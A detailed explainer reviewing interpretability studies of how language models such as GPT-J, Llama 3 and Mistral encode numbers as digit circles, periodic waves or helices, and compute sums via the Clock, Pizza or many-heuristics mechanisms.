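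Zhou and colleagues could study only the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, because they had no access to the models' internal values. All the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of ten, as were 87 per cent of PaLM-2's. The researchers hypothesised from this similarity that periodic components are critical in these models too. The errors do suggest that the models determine the last digit separately from the rest of the number. But a model that adds one column at a time, without periodic components, would make the same kind of error whenever it got the tens or hundreds digit wrong.

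## One circle for each decimal digit

Because language models made errors in multiples of ten, Levy and Geva proposed that the models store the digits of a number separately. Using probes, they found a circle for each decimal digit in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They released their paper in October 2024 and published it in 2025.

### What the wrong answers suggest

Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to solve 5,000 addition problems, each with seven numbers and a sum below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. When the model added four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and often it wasn't the last one. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, for example, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. GPT-4o is more accurate, so they gave it 15 numbers at a time, and most of its errors were also multiples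 of 10.

They argue that if a model added up sizes and then turned the total into a token, small inaccuracies would scatter its wrong answers in a bell curve around the correct one. They also asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differ in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. A model that compares imprecise sizes should do worst when only the units digit differs. Llama 3 8B was wrong on 6 per cent of those pairs, 3 per cent of pairs with different tens digits and 8 per cent of pairs with different hundreds digits.

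Faulty carrying could also explain the addition errors. A model that encodes both numbers in 347 + 285 perfectly will still answer 622 instead of 632 if it forgets the carry from the units column, or 532 if it forgets the carry from the tens column. Each answer has one wrong digit and is off by exactly 10 or 100. Such mistakes are more likely when adding seven numbers, because the carry from the units column can be anything from 0 to 6. A wave encoding can also produce these errors, as happened with the filtered GPT-2-XL. The comparison task is better evidence because it needs no carrying, but it is evidence only against the idea that the model encodes a number as a single imprecise magnitude.

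Later studies of longer sums suggest that carrying is a source of errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading 2025 models on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model misaligns the two numbers, as if one had shifted by a few places. In the other, which they call a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

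Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, in which one digit is off by exactly 1, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were shifts. The close carry errors cluster where the next column adds up to 9 or 10, which simply misreading a digit would not explain. The shifts seem to come from tokenization. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which read digits in groups of three, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini models, which read single digits, usually shifted it by one.

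Carrying is hard for language models because they write the answer from left to right. The first digit of the answer to 347 + 253 depends on whether the tens column carries. That column adds up to 9, so it carries only if the units column does. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models look only one column ahead, which is not far enough here.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked for the carry inside Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. For each digit of the answer, they calculated a "carry potential" by dividing the sums of the columns to its right by 10, 100 and so on, then adding the results. For the first digit of 347 + 252, the carry potential is 9/10 + 9/100 = 0.99, and for 347 + 253 it is 9/10 + 10/100 = 1.00. The correct carry is the whole-number part of the carry potential, so it is 0 in the first sum and 1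 in the second.

The model's errors clustered where the potential was close to a whole number. That would happen if the model estimated the potential with a small random error, which Wen and colleagues put at about 0.05, and then rounded down. They also used probes to correct the model's answers. Combining a probe's estimate of the column sum with the true carry got 96.0 per cent of the digits right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the true column sum and a probe's estimate of the carry. The carry was therefore the larger source of error, and the off-by-one digits are weak evidence of how the model encodes the numbers it reads.

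For multiplication, however, *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found no clustering of errors around whole-number carry potentials in five small open models given 16,991 problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent expected by chance. Small errors on a digit circle would instead change the parity, turning a 4 into a 3 or a 5. A separate component of period 2 would fit these errors better. But the effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in a Llama and a Gemma model, and Bolton and colleagues did not examine any hidden states.

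### Earlier evidence for the last digit

Researchers had already found something like a code for the units digit. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found that some attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, turn a token into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or 1 into 2. They found these heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

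To see what information such a head uses, they took the output of the first MLP layer in Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, and broke it down with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each vector from a few features out of a larger set. For each number token, they found the feature whose removal most harmed the head's prediction of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit usually shared that feature. The feature for 2, for instance, was active for 2, 32 and 172, as well as "second", "twelve" and "February".

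These features also affected the head's output. When Gould and colleagues subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head favoured "eighth", as it does after "seventh". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such swaps worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53 per cent for months. Swaps to a smaller digit mostly failed, because the head is biased towards larger numbers. The method did not work for days of the week or letters.

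They then trained linear probes to read a number's remainder after division by each integer from 2 to 25. The probe for 10 was among the most accurate on number tokens and the best on numbers written as words or Roman numerals, which it had not seen in training. But Levy and Geva point out that this work did not go beyond the units digit.

### Reading every digit from a circle

For their own probes, Levy and Geva gave each model the numbers up to 2,000, one at a time and with no other text, and saved the hidden state h at the last token. They used 1,800 of the numbers for fitting and 200 for testing. For each digit position they fitted a matrix P with two rows, choosing the weights that minimise the total over all training numbers of

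|P h − (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))|²

Here t is the digit and b is the base, which is 10 for ordinary decimal digits. To read a digit from a new hidden state, they calculated the angle of the point P h and converted it:

digit = b/(2π) × angle, rounded to the nearest whole number

The method works for any base. For example, 347 in base 5 is written 2342, because 2 × 125 + 3 × 25 + 4 × 5 + 2 = 347. Levy and Geva fitted probes for every base from 2 to 14, and for 1000 and 2000. A reading counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table shows the accuracy for some of these bases, both averaged over all layers from the third onwards and in the best layer.

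| Base | Digits needed up to 1,999 | Llama 3 8B, average | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 16% | 13% | 24% | 28% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% | 72% | 84% | 98% |
| 7 | 4 | 8% | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 4 | 91% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| 13 | 3 | 6% | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| 1000 | 2 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 14% |
| 2000 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% |

No base other than 5 and 10 averaged more than 16 per cent. Small bases are at a slight disadvantage because they need more digits, which gives the probes more chances to fail. But base 13 needs fewer digits than base 10 and still averaged only 6 per cent, so the hidden states do favour base 10. In Mistral 7B this could be because each digit is its own token, but in Llama 3 it must come from training.

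Base 2000 represents the whole value as one position on a single circle. The low score shows that the models don't encode the value precisely in this form, but they may still encode it roughly. Neighbouring numbers are only 0.18° apart, so with a typical angle error of 7°, a probe would recover the exact number only about 1 per cent of the time. About two-thirds of its readings would still fall within 40 of the true value.

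The result for base 5 shows that the hidden states contain more than decimal digit circles. The last digit of n in base 5 is n mod 5, so its circle goes round twice each time the circle for the decimal units digit goes round once. No linear map can turn one circuit into two, so the probes must have used something else, such as a wave of period 5, which Zhou and colleagues had found in other models.

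The probes also partly worked on numbers written as words. Levy and Geva tested the Llama 3 probes on "zero" to "fifty" without further training, and the layer 14 probes decoded 68.6 per cent of the words correctly. At least part of the encoding therefore doesn't depend on whether a number is written in digits or words.

### Turning 375 into 325

To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the circles, Levy and Geva edited them. They gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally completes with 375. At layer 3, they flipped the sign of both coordinates on one digit's circle, which changes that digit by five, so editing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. They did this for each digit of every number from 0 to 999.

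| Digit flipped | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

An answer counts as "close" if it misses the target by no more than about 1 in the flipped digit. For the hundreds digit, that allows an error of up to about 100, so a random answer would pass nearly a fifth of the time. For the tens digit, a random answer would pass only about 2 per cent of the time, so a score of 50 per cent is much stronger evidence than it would be for the hundreds digit. Replacing the number with a random one would give the exact target 0.1 per cent of the time.

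The linear edit used for comparison produced the exact target number less than 1 per cent of the time. But a magnitude direction is imprecise, so an edit along it would rarely produce the exact target even if the model relied on that direction. A fairer comparison would also count how often the linear edit came close.

The flip test has two limitations. First, after reversing the digit's coordinates, Levy and Geva multiplied them by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They reasoned that the model might encode the same number in several ways and that a stronger signal would outweigh the other encodings, but multiplying by 19 also pushes the hidden state far outside its normal range. Second, the task was to add zero, which only requires the model to repeat the number. The test is therefore evidence that the model reads the edited directions when it reproduces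 a number, but not that it uses them to add.

Levy and Geva suggest two possible reasons why most flips missed the exact target. The model may also encode the number in other ways, or some of the information may have moved to later positions before layer 3. They acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out redundant encodings alongside the digit circles.

They also suggest that a model might keep the digits apart to limit the effect of small errors. If it stored 120 by its overall size, an error of 1 per cent could turn it into 121. On a digit circle, the same relative error is too small to change any digit, so the model can recover the exact number after each operation. They suggest that the base is 10 because numbers in the training text appear in decimal form and models often need individual digits.

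### Digit circle or smooth wave?

The units circle is the same as the wave of period 10, so only the other digits can show whether a model uses digit circles or smooth waves. For the tens digit, Levy and Geva's tests can barely distinguish the two.

If t is the tens digit and u the units digit, a number's angle is 36° × t on the tens circle and 36° × t + 3.6° × u on the wave of period 100. The units digit averages 4.5, so the angle on the wave is 16.2° larger on average. A circular probe can remove this average difference because its matrix can rotate the wave by any fixed angle.

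| Number | Tens circle | Wave of period 100 | Wave turned back by 16.2° | Nearest digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 144° | 144.0° | 127.8° | 4 |
| 347 | 144° | 169.2° | 153.0° | 4 |
| 349 | 144° | 176.4° | 160.2° | 4 |
| 350 | 180° | 180.0° | 163.8° | 5 |

After the rotation, the wave's angle is never more than 16.2° from that of the correct digit. The probe picks the wrong digit only if the difference exceeds 18°, half the angle between adjacent digits. A circular probe could therefore read every tens digit correctly from a hidden state that contained no tens circle. If noise caused a typical angle error of 2°, the probe would still get the tens digit right about 96 per cent of the time.

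The flip test has the same weakness. Reversing the sign of both coordinates of the period-100 wave rotates it by 180°, or half a period, which shifts the number by 50. So 375 becomes 325 or 425, and only 325 keeps the hundreds digit. The tens circle also predicts 325.

A Fourier transform shows how similar the two encodings are. If all pairs of last digits are equally common, the tens circle consists of waves with periods 100/k for k = 1, 9, 11, 19, 21 and so on. The share of its variance in each wave is

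(sin 18° / (10 × sin(1.8° × k)))²

The wave of period 100 (k = 1) accounts for 96.8 per cent of the total. The other waves account for the remaining 3.2 per cent and turn the smooth wave into ten steps.

Levy and Geva also projected hidden states onto their two main directions of variation. In layer 2 of Llama 3 8B, the numbers from 0 to 999 formed a half circle in order of size, with a second half circle for the numbers from 0 to 99. They took this as a sign that digits are encoded on a circle, but numbers arranged by size along a bent line would look much the same. A digit circle should place 9 next to 0, but a half circle puts them at opposite ends. Wen and colleagues similarly found that the hidden states for the output digits 0 and 9 lay far apart in the last layer of Qwen3-4B. When Levy and Geva averaged the hidden states of all numbers with the same tens digit, the ten averages did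 form a circular pattern. But averaging a smooth wave of period 100 this way also gives ten evenly spaced points on a circle.

The noise argument doesn't favour digit circles either. Once the wave of period 10 has been used to determine that a number ends in 7, the wave of period 100 only has to separate endings such as 37, 47 and 57, which are 36° apart, the same spacing as neighbouring digits on the tens circle. Other research gives reasons to take the wave reading seriously. For example, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* reports equivalent structures made of sine waves in different families of models.

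For the hundreds digit, the evidence slightly favours something sharper than a smooth wave. A probe could in principle read that digit from the wave of period 1000, but with almost no margin for error, because the wave's angle can be up to 17.8° from that of the correct digit. The base-1000 probes, which were trained to read this wave directly, averaged 1 per cent accuracy or less. If the errors follow a bell curve, that implies a typical angle error of at least 14°, at which the wave would give the correct hundreds digit only about two-thirds of the time. The base-10 probes read all the digits correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. However, base 1000 also needs a thousands digit, whose circle places 0 and 1 only 0.36° apart, and errors in that digit may have lowered the base-1000 score.

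A base-100 probe would be the matching test for the tens digit, but Levy and Geva did not try one. If a hidden state held only the tens and units circles, this probe could not track a number's position within each group of ten, so it would read the last two digits correctly only about one time in ten. If the hidden state instead held a smooth wave of period 100, the probe would succeed more than 60 per cent of the time with a typical angle error of 2°.

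The probes' unrounded angles would also help distinguish a tens circle from a wave. With a tens circle, the angle should stay constant from 340 to 349 and then jump by 36° at 350. With a wave, it should rise steadily, and the probe's mistakes should be concentrated among numbers ending in 0 or 9, which are closest to the boundary between two tens digits.

A third test is to look for the weak waves that a tens circle has and a smooth wave of period 100 lacks. The strongest has a period of about 11.1 and carries 1.2 per cent of the circle's variance, and the next has a period of about 9.1 and carries 0.8 per cent. In a Fourier transform over the numbers from 0 to 999, the component at a period of 11.1 would be about a ninth as high as the one at 100, so it would be easy to miss next to the strong peaks at 10 and 100.

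## The helix found in GPT-J and the addition method built on it

In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled how GPT-J represents numbers, using smooth waves instead of digit circles. They combined four waves with a straight line to form a generalized helix, and argued that the model adds two numbers by adding their angles on it. This method, called the Clock algorithm, comes from research on much smaller networks.

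### How a small network adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the networks behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. The numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. After training on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, the network answered almost all the others correctly.

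The researchers then worked out its method from its weights and activations. The embedding places every number on five circles. On each circle the number n sits at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113 and k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. To find the angle of the sum, the network uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

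The logit for each possible answer c is then made up of the terms cos(w(a + b − c)) from the five circles. All five terms reach their maximum together only when c is the correct answer.

A network can easily add two vectors, but the identities require it to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, which is harder. Nanda and colleagues found these products in the activations of the MLP layer. For k = 14, one direction in those activations came out as 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), which is very nearly 44 times the first identity. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, while removing everything except the five cut its loss (the error measure used in training) by 70 per cent.

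The same identities work for ordinary addition if the circles have decimal periods. Here is 18 + 4 on circles of periods 10 and 100:

| | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of 18 | 288° | 64.8° |
| Cosine, sine for 18 | 0.309, −0.951 | 0.426, 0.905 |
| Angle of 4 | 144° | 14.4° |
| Cosine, sine for 4 | −0.809, 0.588 | 0.969, 0.249 |
| Cosine, sine for the sum | 0.309, 0.951 | 0.187, 0.982 |
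| Angle of the sum | 72° | 79.2° |
| Meaning | ends in 2 | 22 |

On the circle of period 10, the cosine for the sum is 0.309 × (−0.809) − (−0.951) × 0.588 = −0.250 + 0.559 = 0.309. The sine is 0.769 + 0.182 = 0.951. These are the coordinates of 72°, or two steps of 36°.

Adding 18 and 4 involves a carry, but the method doesn't need a separate step for it, because the angle on the circle of period 100 moves past the position for 20. On a circle for the tens digit, 18 would be at 36° and 4 at 0°. Adding those angles would give a tens digit of 1, and the model would still have to add the carry.

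### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave the Clock algorithm its name and described a rival that needs no multiplication. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the average of the two points on the circle, which usually lies somewhere inside it. The average is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

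The point therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the sum's angle, so the line's direction depends only on the sum. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t, the network can approximately double the angle using absolute values, which are easy for an MLP layer to compute.

This method's weakness is the factor in front, which depends on the difference between the two numbers. If they sit on opposite sides of the circle, their average is the centre, which has no direction. On a circle of period 10, for example, 18 + 3 and 17 + 2 both average to the centre, although one sum ends in 1 and the other in 9. A network can get around this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings of a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent for three circles.

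The algorithm a network learned seemed to depend on its attention layer. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and networks whose attention weights were held constant learned the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues argue that this is because attention can multiply, while absolute values are easier for the other layers to compute.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this division. They trained hundreds of networks and found that both designs begin by adding the two points as vectors. They conclude that the Clock in Zhong and colleagues' form "does not occur naturally in practice". The networks' outputs still lie roughly on a circle for the sum, so the dispute is over how a network gets from the two input circles to that one. The researchers studied only modular addition, so their result doesn't settle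 what a large language model does.

### Fitting the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.0 per cent correctly, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent. They focused on GPT-J because its MLP layers are simpler than Llama's. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, they did not fine-tune any of the models.

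The researchers first ran GPT-J on 360 consecutive single-token whole numbers and saved the hidden state after the first layer. A Fourier transform of these states showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, along with many strong long-period components. The peak at period 2 disappeared when they used 361 numbers, because a list of 361 entries has no component with a period of exactly 2, so a pattern of odd and even numbers spreads over neighbouring periods. They therefore treat the Fourier transform as preliminary and rely on later tests to show that period 2 matters.

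They also looked at the first principal component, the direction in which the hidden states vary most. From 0 to 99, the position along it rises almost linearly with the number. At 100 it jumps, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. The helix therefore describes only numbers below 100. In a blog post about the paper, Kantamneni and Tegmark also justify including a line by noting that it isn't obvious how a model could tell which of two numbers is larger from periodic components alone.

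Their formula for the hidden state of a number a is

h = C B(a)

B(a) is a list of nine values: the number itself, followed by a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 18 the list is

18; 1, 0; −0.809, −0.588; 0.309, −0.951; 0.426, 0.905

C is a matrix with nine columns, one for each value in the list, and each column is a direction in the hidden state. Only eight of the columns are useful, because the sine of period 2 is zero for every whole number. With a line and one circle, the points would wind like a coiled spring. The generalized helix has four circles that share one line. To find C, the researchers reduced the hidden states to 100 dimensions and used linear regression.

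The data support period 100 less directly than periods 2, 5 and 10. The Fourier transform of a list of 360 numbers has components at periods of 90 and 120 but none at 100, and long periods are hard to tell apart from each other and from a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they chose 100 partly because of its strength and partly because people write numbers in base ten. When they later analysed the neurons most important for addition, the most common periods were again 2, 5, 10 and 100.

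### Replacing a number with its fitted helix

The researchers used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix, since a good fit alone doesn't show this. Suppose the prompt is 57 + 4. They replace the hidden state at 57 with the point for 18 on the fitted helix and measure how much the logit for 22 rises. If the fit leaves out something the model needs, the logit should rise less than it does when they patch in the real hidden state for 18.

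Three other descriptions of similar size served as comparisons for the helix: the four circles without the line, the first nine principal components of the real hidden state (labelled PCA), and a polynomial with terms from a to a⁹. The table gives the average rise in the correct answer's logit at each description's best layer, for addition and five other tasks.

| Task | Real hidden state | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
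|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86 per cent of the effect of the real hidden state, while the polynomial achieves only 37 per cent. The polynomial includes the straight line and can follow a wave of period 100, but it can change direction at most eight times, and a wave of period 10 does so about 20 times between 0 and 99. The low score therefore shows that the model can do little with a number's size alone.

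Several controls make it unlikely that the helix succeeds just because it is a flexible formula. When the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix had no useful effect. When they fitted it to 80 per cent of the numbers and patched in the other 20 per cent, it still did better than PCA. A helix fitted to the second number in the sum also worked. Removing the helix directions from the hidden state did about as much damage as removing the whole state, although ablation can also do harm by producing unusual states.

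Outside addition, the results are mixed. The helix does worse than PCA on rounded division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The last task only requires GPT-J to repeat the number, yet the helix achieves just 68 per cent of the full effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the hidden states probably contain structure that the helix leaves out. On the division task, the polynomial does exactly as well as the helix. That makes sense if the task depends mostly on size, since all the numbers from 20 to 24 have the same answer.

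### How much the line contributes

Adding the line to the circles raises the score for addition from 6.83 to 7.21, about 5 per cent of the full effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as a sign that the model adds mainly with the periodic components. Size may still matter, because the circle of period 100 already carries much of the same information as the line. In GPT-J, the directions for the line and for the sine of period 100 overlap, whereas most of the other helix directions are nearly at right angles. In Pythia-6.9B, the best helix with a single circle used period 100, and the best one with two circles added period 10.

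The scoring method may also understate the role of the helix's linear component, because it counts only the logit of the correct answer. If the correct answer is 22, a patch that raised the logits of 12 and 32 just as much would score no worse, yet information about a number's size is most useful for ruling out such answers.

The line could matter more for the answer than for the two numbers being added. All four periods divide 100, so 30 and 130 have the same position on every circle. Two numbers below 100 can sum to as much as 198, so the model needs something else to distinguish answers that differ by 100. The line or a longer wave could do this. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many late neurons affect the logits in a pattern with a period of about 200, and suggest that the pattern may serve this purpose.

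The researchers also tested whether GPT-J could add with the line alone. They fitted a straight line to the hidden states of the numbers from 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997, and added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this gave the correct answer less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J itself. Despite the high R², the typical error is about 1.6 for each number, which is too large to find exact sums reliably. The researchers suggest that the circles protect the model from this kind of error.

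### From two helices to one

In a prompt such as "18 + 4 =", the two numbers sit at different positions, and GPT-J has to produce the answer at the last one. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that it does so in four steps:

1. The model represents 18 and 4 as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for 22.
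4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with some help from attention heads, turn that helix into logits.

For the second step, the researchers patched GPT-J's 448 attention heads and found that 20 of them accounted for about 84 per cent of the combined effect of all the heads. They sorted these 20 by what their outputs contained and how those outputs reached the answer. Eleven mainly carry the helices for a and b from the number tokens. Five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, take the helix for a + b from earlier MLPs and pass it to the logits. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both and may help to build the sum. When the researchers replaced each head's output with the helices assigned to it, the 20 heads kept almost 80 per cent of their effect.

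MLPs affect the answer more than attention does. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs at the last token, all in layers 14 to 27, had 95 per cent of the effect of patching all 28. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for a + b describes the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and these outputs affect the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19, the MLPs increasingly affect the logits directly. At some layers, the nine-term helix for a + b describes the hidden state at the last token better than 27 principal components do.

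The researchers then looked at single neurons. They found that 4,587 neurons, about 1 per cent of those in GPT-J's MLPs, were enough for the model to answer 80 per cent of the prompts when all the others were held at their average values. They described the input to each of these neurons with a formula that contains a line and four waves for each of a, b and a + b. Each formula has 27 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the 10,000 possible sums. When the researchers replaced the neurons' real inputs with the formulas, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of its performance. The formulas rely mostly on the waves for a and b in layers 14 to 18, and mostly on those for a + b from layer 19.

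Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded from GPT-J's errors that the fault lies in the last step, where the model turns the helix into logits. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. If the cause were a failure to carry, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, but there was no significant difference. The logits have a strong wave of period 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer also get high logits. The logits also tend to fall as numbers get larger, which would explain why low answers are more common.

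### The step that nobody observed

The experiments show helices for a and b before layers 14 to 18 and a helix for a + b after those layers, but not how the MLPs compute the a + b helix from the other two. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities, but write that they could not isolate this computation.

The neuron formulas cannot show whether the model multiplies sines and cosines, because they describe only each neuron's input, which is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates. If the hidden state consists of helices, that sum must be a mixture of lines and waves. Any multiplication would have to happen afterwards, in the non-linear part of the MLP, which is where Nanda and colleagues had found the products in their small network.

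The Pizza algorithm would also start from the circles for a and b and end with the circle for a + b, so it fits most of this evidence too. The two algorithms make different predictions about pairs such as 18 + 3, whose last digits differ by five. With the Pizza algorithm, the signal for the sum on the circle of period 10 should almost vanish for these pairs, while with the Clock it should be as strong as for any other pair. The fit doesn't test this, because the helix for a + b has the same size for every pair with the same sum. In Zhong and colleagues' networks, the Pizza was also the method that did not use multiplication in the attention layer. If GPT-J's MLPs do most of the computation, as Kantamneni and Tegmark found, something like the Pizza is at least as plausible as the Clock.

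"Clock algorithm" is therefore best read here as describing the result, in which GPT-J produces the position on each circle that it would get by adding the two angles. The evidence for this result is fairly strong for GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and weaker for Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, the helix describes the numbers being added well, but the helix for a + b has much less effect at the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that Llama probably combines several methods, and other researchers attribute its arithmetic to many neurons that each follow a simple rule. Llama's MLP layers, unlike GPT-J's, can multiply two sets of values directly. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues later found 28 neurons in those layers that combine the two numbers on circles of several decimal periods (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026).

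### Do the attention layers or the MLPs find the last digit?

Zhou and colleagues had concluded that attention layers do most of the modular part of addition, such as finding the last digit, while MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead argue that the MLPs build the whole helix for the sum, including the short periods that determine the last digit, and that attention mostly moves information.

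Part of the difference may come from the models, since Zhou and colleagues ran their main experiments on the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, while Kantamneni and Tegmark used an unmodified GPT-J. But Zhou and colleagues also found short waves in the outputs of both kinds of GPT-J layer.

The methods differ as well. Zhou and colleagues measured what each layer contributes directly to the logits, which doesn't show where the contribution came from. By that measure, the five late heads in GPT-J that pass on the finished helix would appear to favour numbers with the correct last digit, even though earlier MLPs had computed that digit. Activation patching also counts a layer's indirect effects through later layers, so it attributes more of the result to the MLPs that build the sum.

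The same explanation could apply to Zhou and colleagues' filter experiment, in which removing short waves from the attention outputs led to wrong last digits. If attention copies the two numbers to the last token, the filter may remove their short waves on the way, leaving the MLPs without the information they need to find the last digit. This result fits both accounts. Filtering only the late attention layers, after the MLPs have built the sum, would help to tell them apart, as would patching the MLPs and attention heads of the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL the way Kantamneni and Tegmark patched those of GPT-J.

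## Addition by many small rules: the rival account

If GPT-J adds with the Clock algorithm, it uses one method for every sum. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They found neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and make answers consistent with that pattern slightly more likely. It takes many of these neurons together to identify the answer. They call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it somewhere between a general algorithm and memorised answers.

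### How the researchers found the rules

The output of an MLP layer is a sum with one term for each neuron:

MLP output = sum over all neurons of (activation × output vector)

A neuron's activation depends on the input, but its output vector is fixed. Applying the model's output matrix to that vector shows which answers the neuron promotes when it is active.

Nikankin and colleagues gave the models bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, so they patched the neurons in those layers one at a time. Keeping the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5 per cent, preserved most of the model's performance when all the others were held at their average values. This gave 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations. The researchers plotted how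 these neurons' activations varied with the two numbers, then drew up a list of rule types.

| Type of rule | Example of when the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | Both numbers leave 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The result has a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | The two numbers are equal |
| Several results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

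A neuron counted as matching a rule if the set of prompts that fit the rule overlapped by at least 60 per cent with an equal-sized set of the prompts that activated the neuron most strongly. By this test, 91 per cent of the neurons matched at least one rule.

That share partly reflects the length of the list, which allowed up to 83 remainder rules for each number and for the result, as well as many ranges and digit patterns. The researchers acknowledge that people chose these categories and that the model may divide up the task differently.

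### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues then set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on prompts that fit the rule, and by less on prompts that did not. They give two reasons why the model still answered most prompts correctly. Each prompt fits several rules, so other neurons still support the right answer, and many neurons stay inactive on some prompts their rule should cover.

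Removing neurons from all the rules that fit a particular prompt reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number from unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The same happened in copies of the model saved earlier in training, from the point where it could first do arithmetic well. The rules therefore don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

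In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B, the incorrect answers had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not explain the model's mistakes. In the incorrect answers, though, those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support than in the correct ones.

The case is strongest for the Llama models, which answered 97 per cent of the additions correctly. GPT-J got only 23 per cent right and Pythia-6.9B 30 per cent, so their neurons are weaker evidence of how a model adds successfully.

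### The same neurons in words and code

A rule for sums would be of limited use if it worked only for prompts like "226 + 68 =". In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied with the format, with Llama 3 8B solving 96.9 per cent of multiplications in code, 75.4 per cent in symbols and 65.3 per cent in words.

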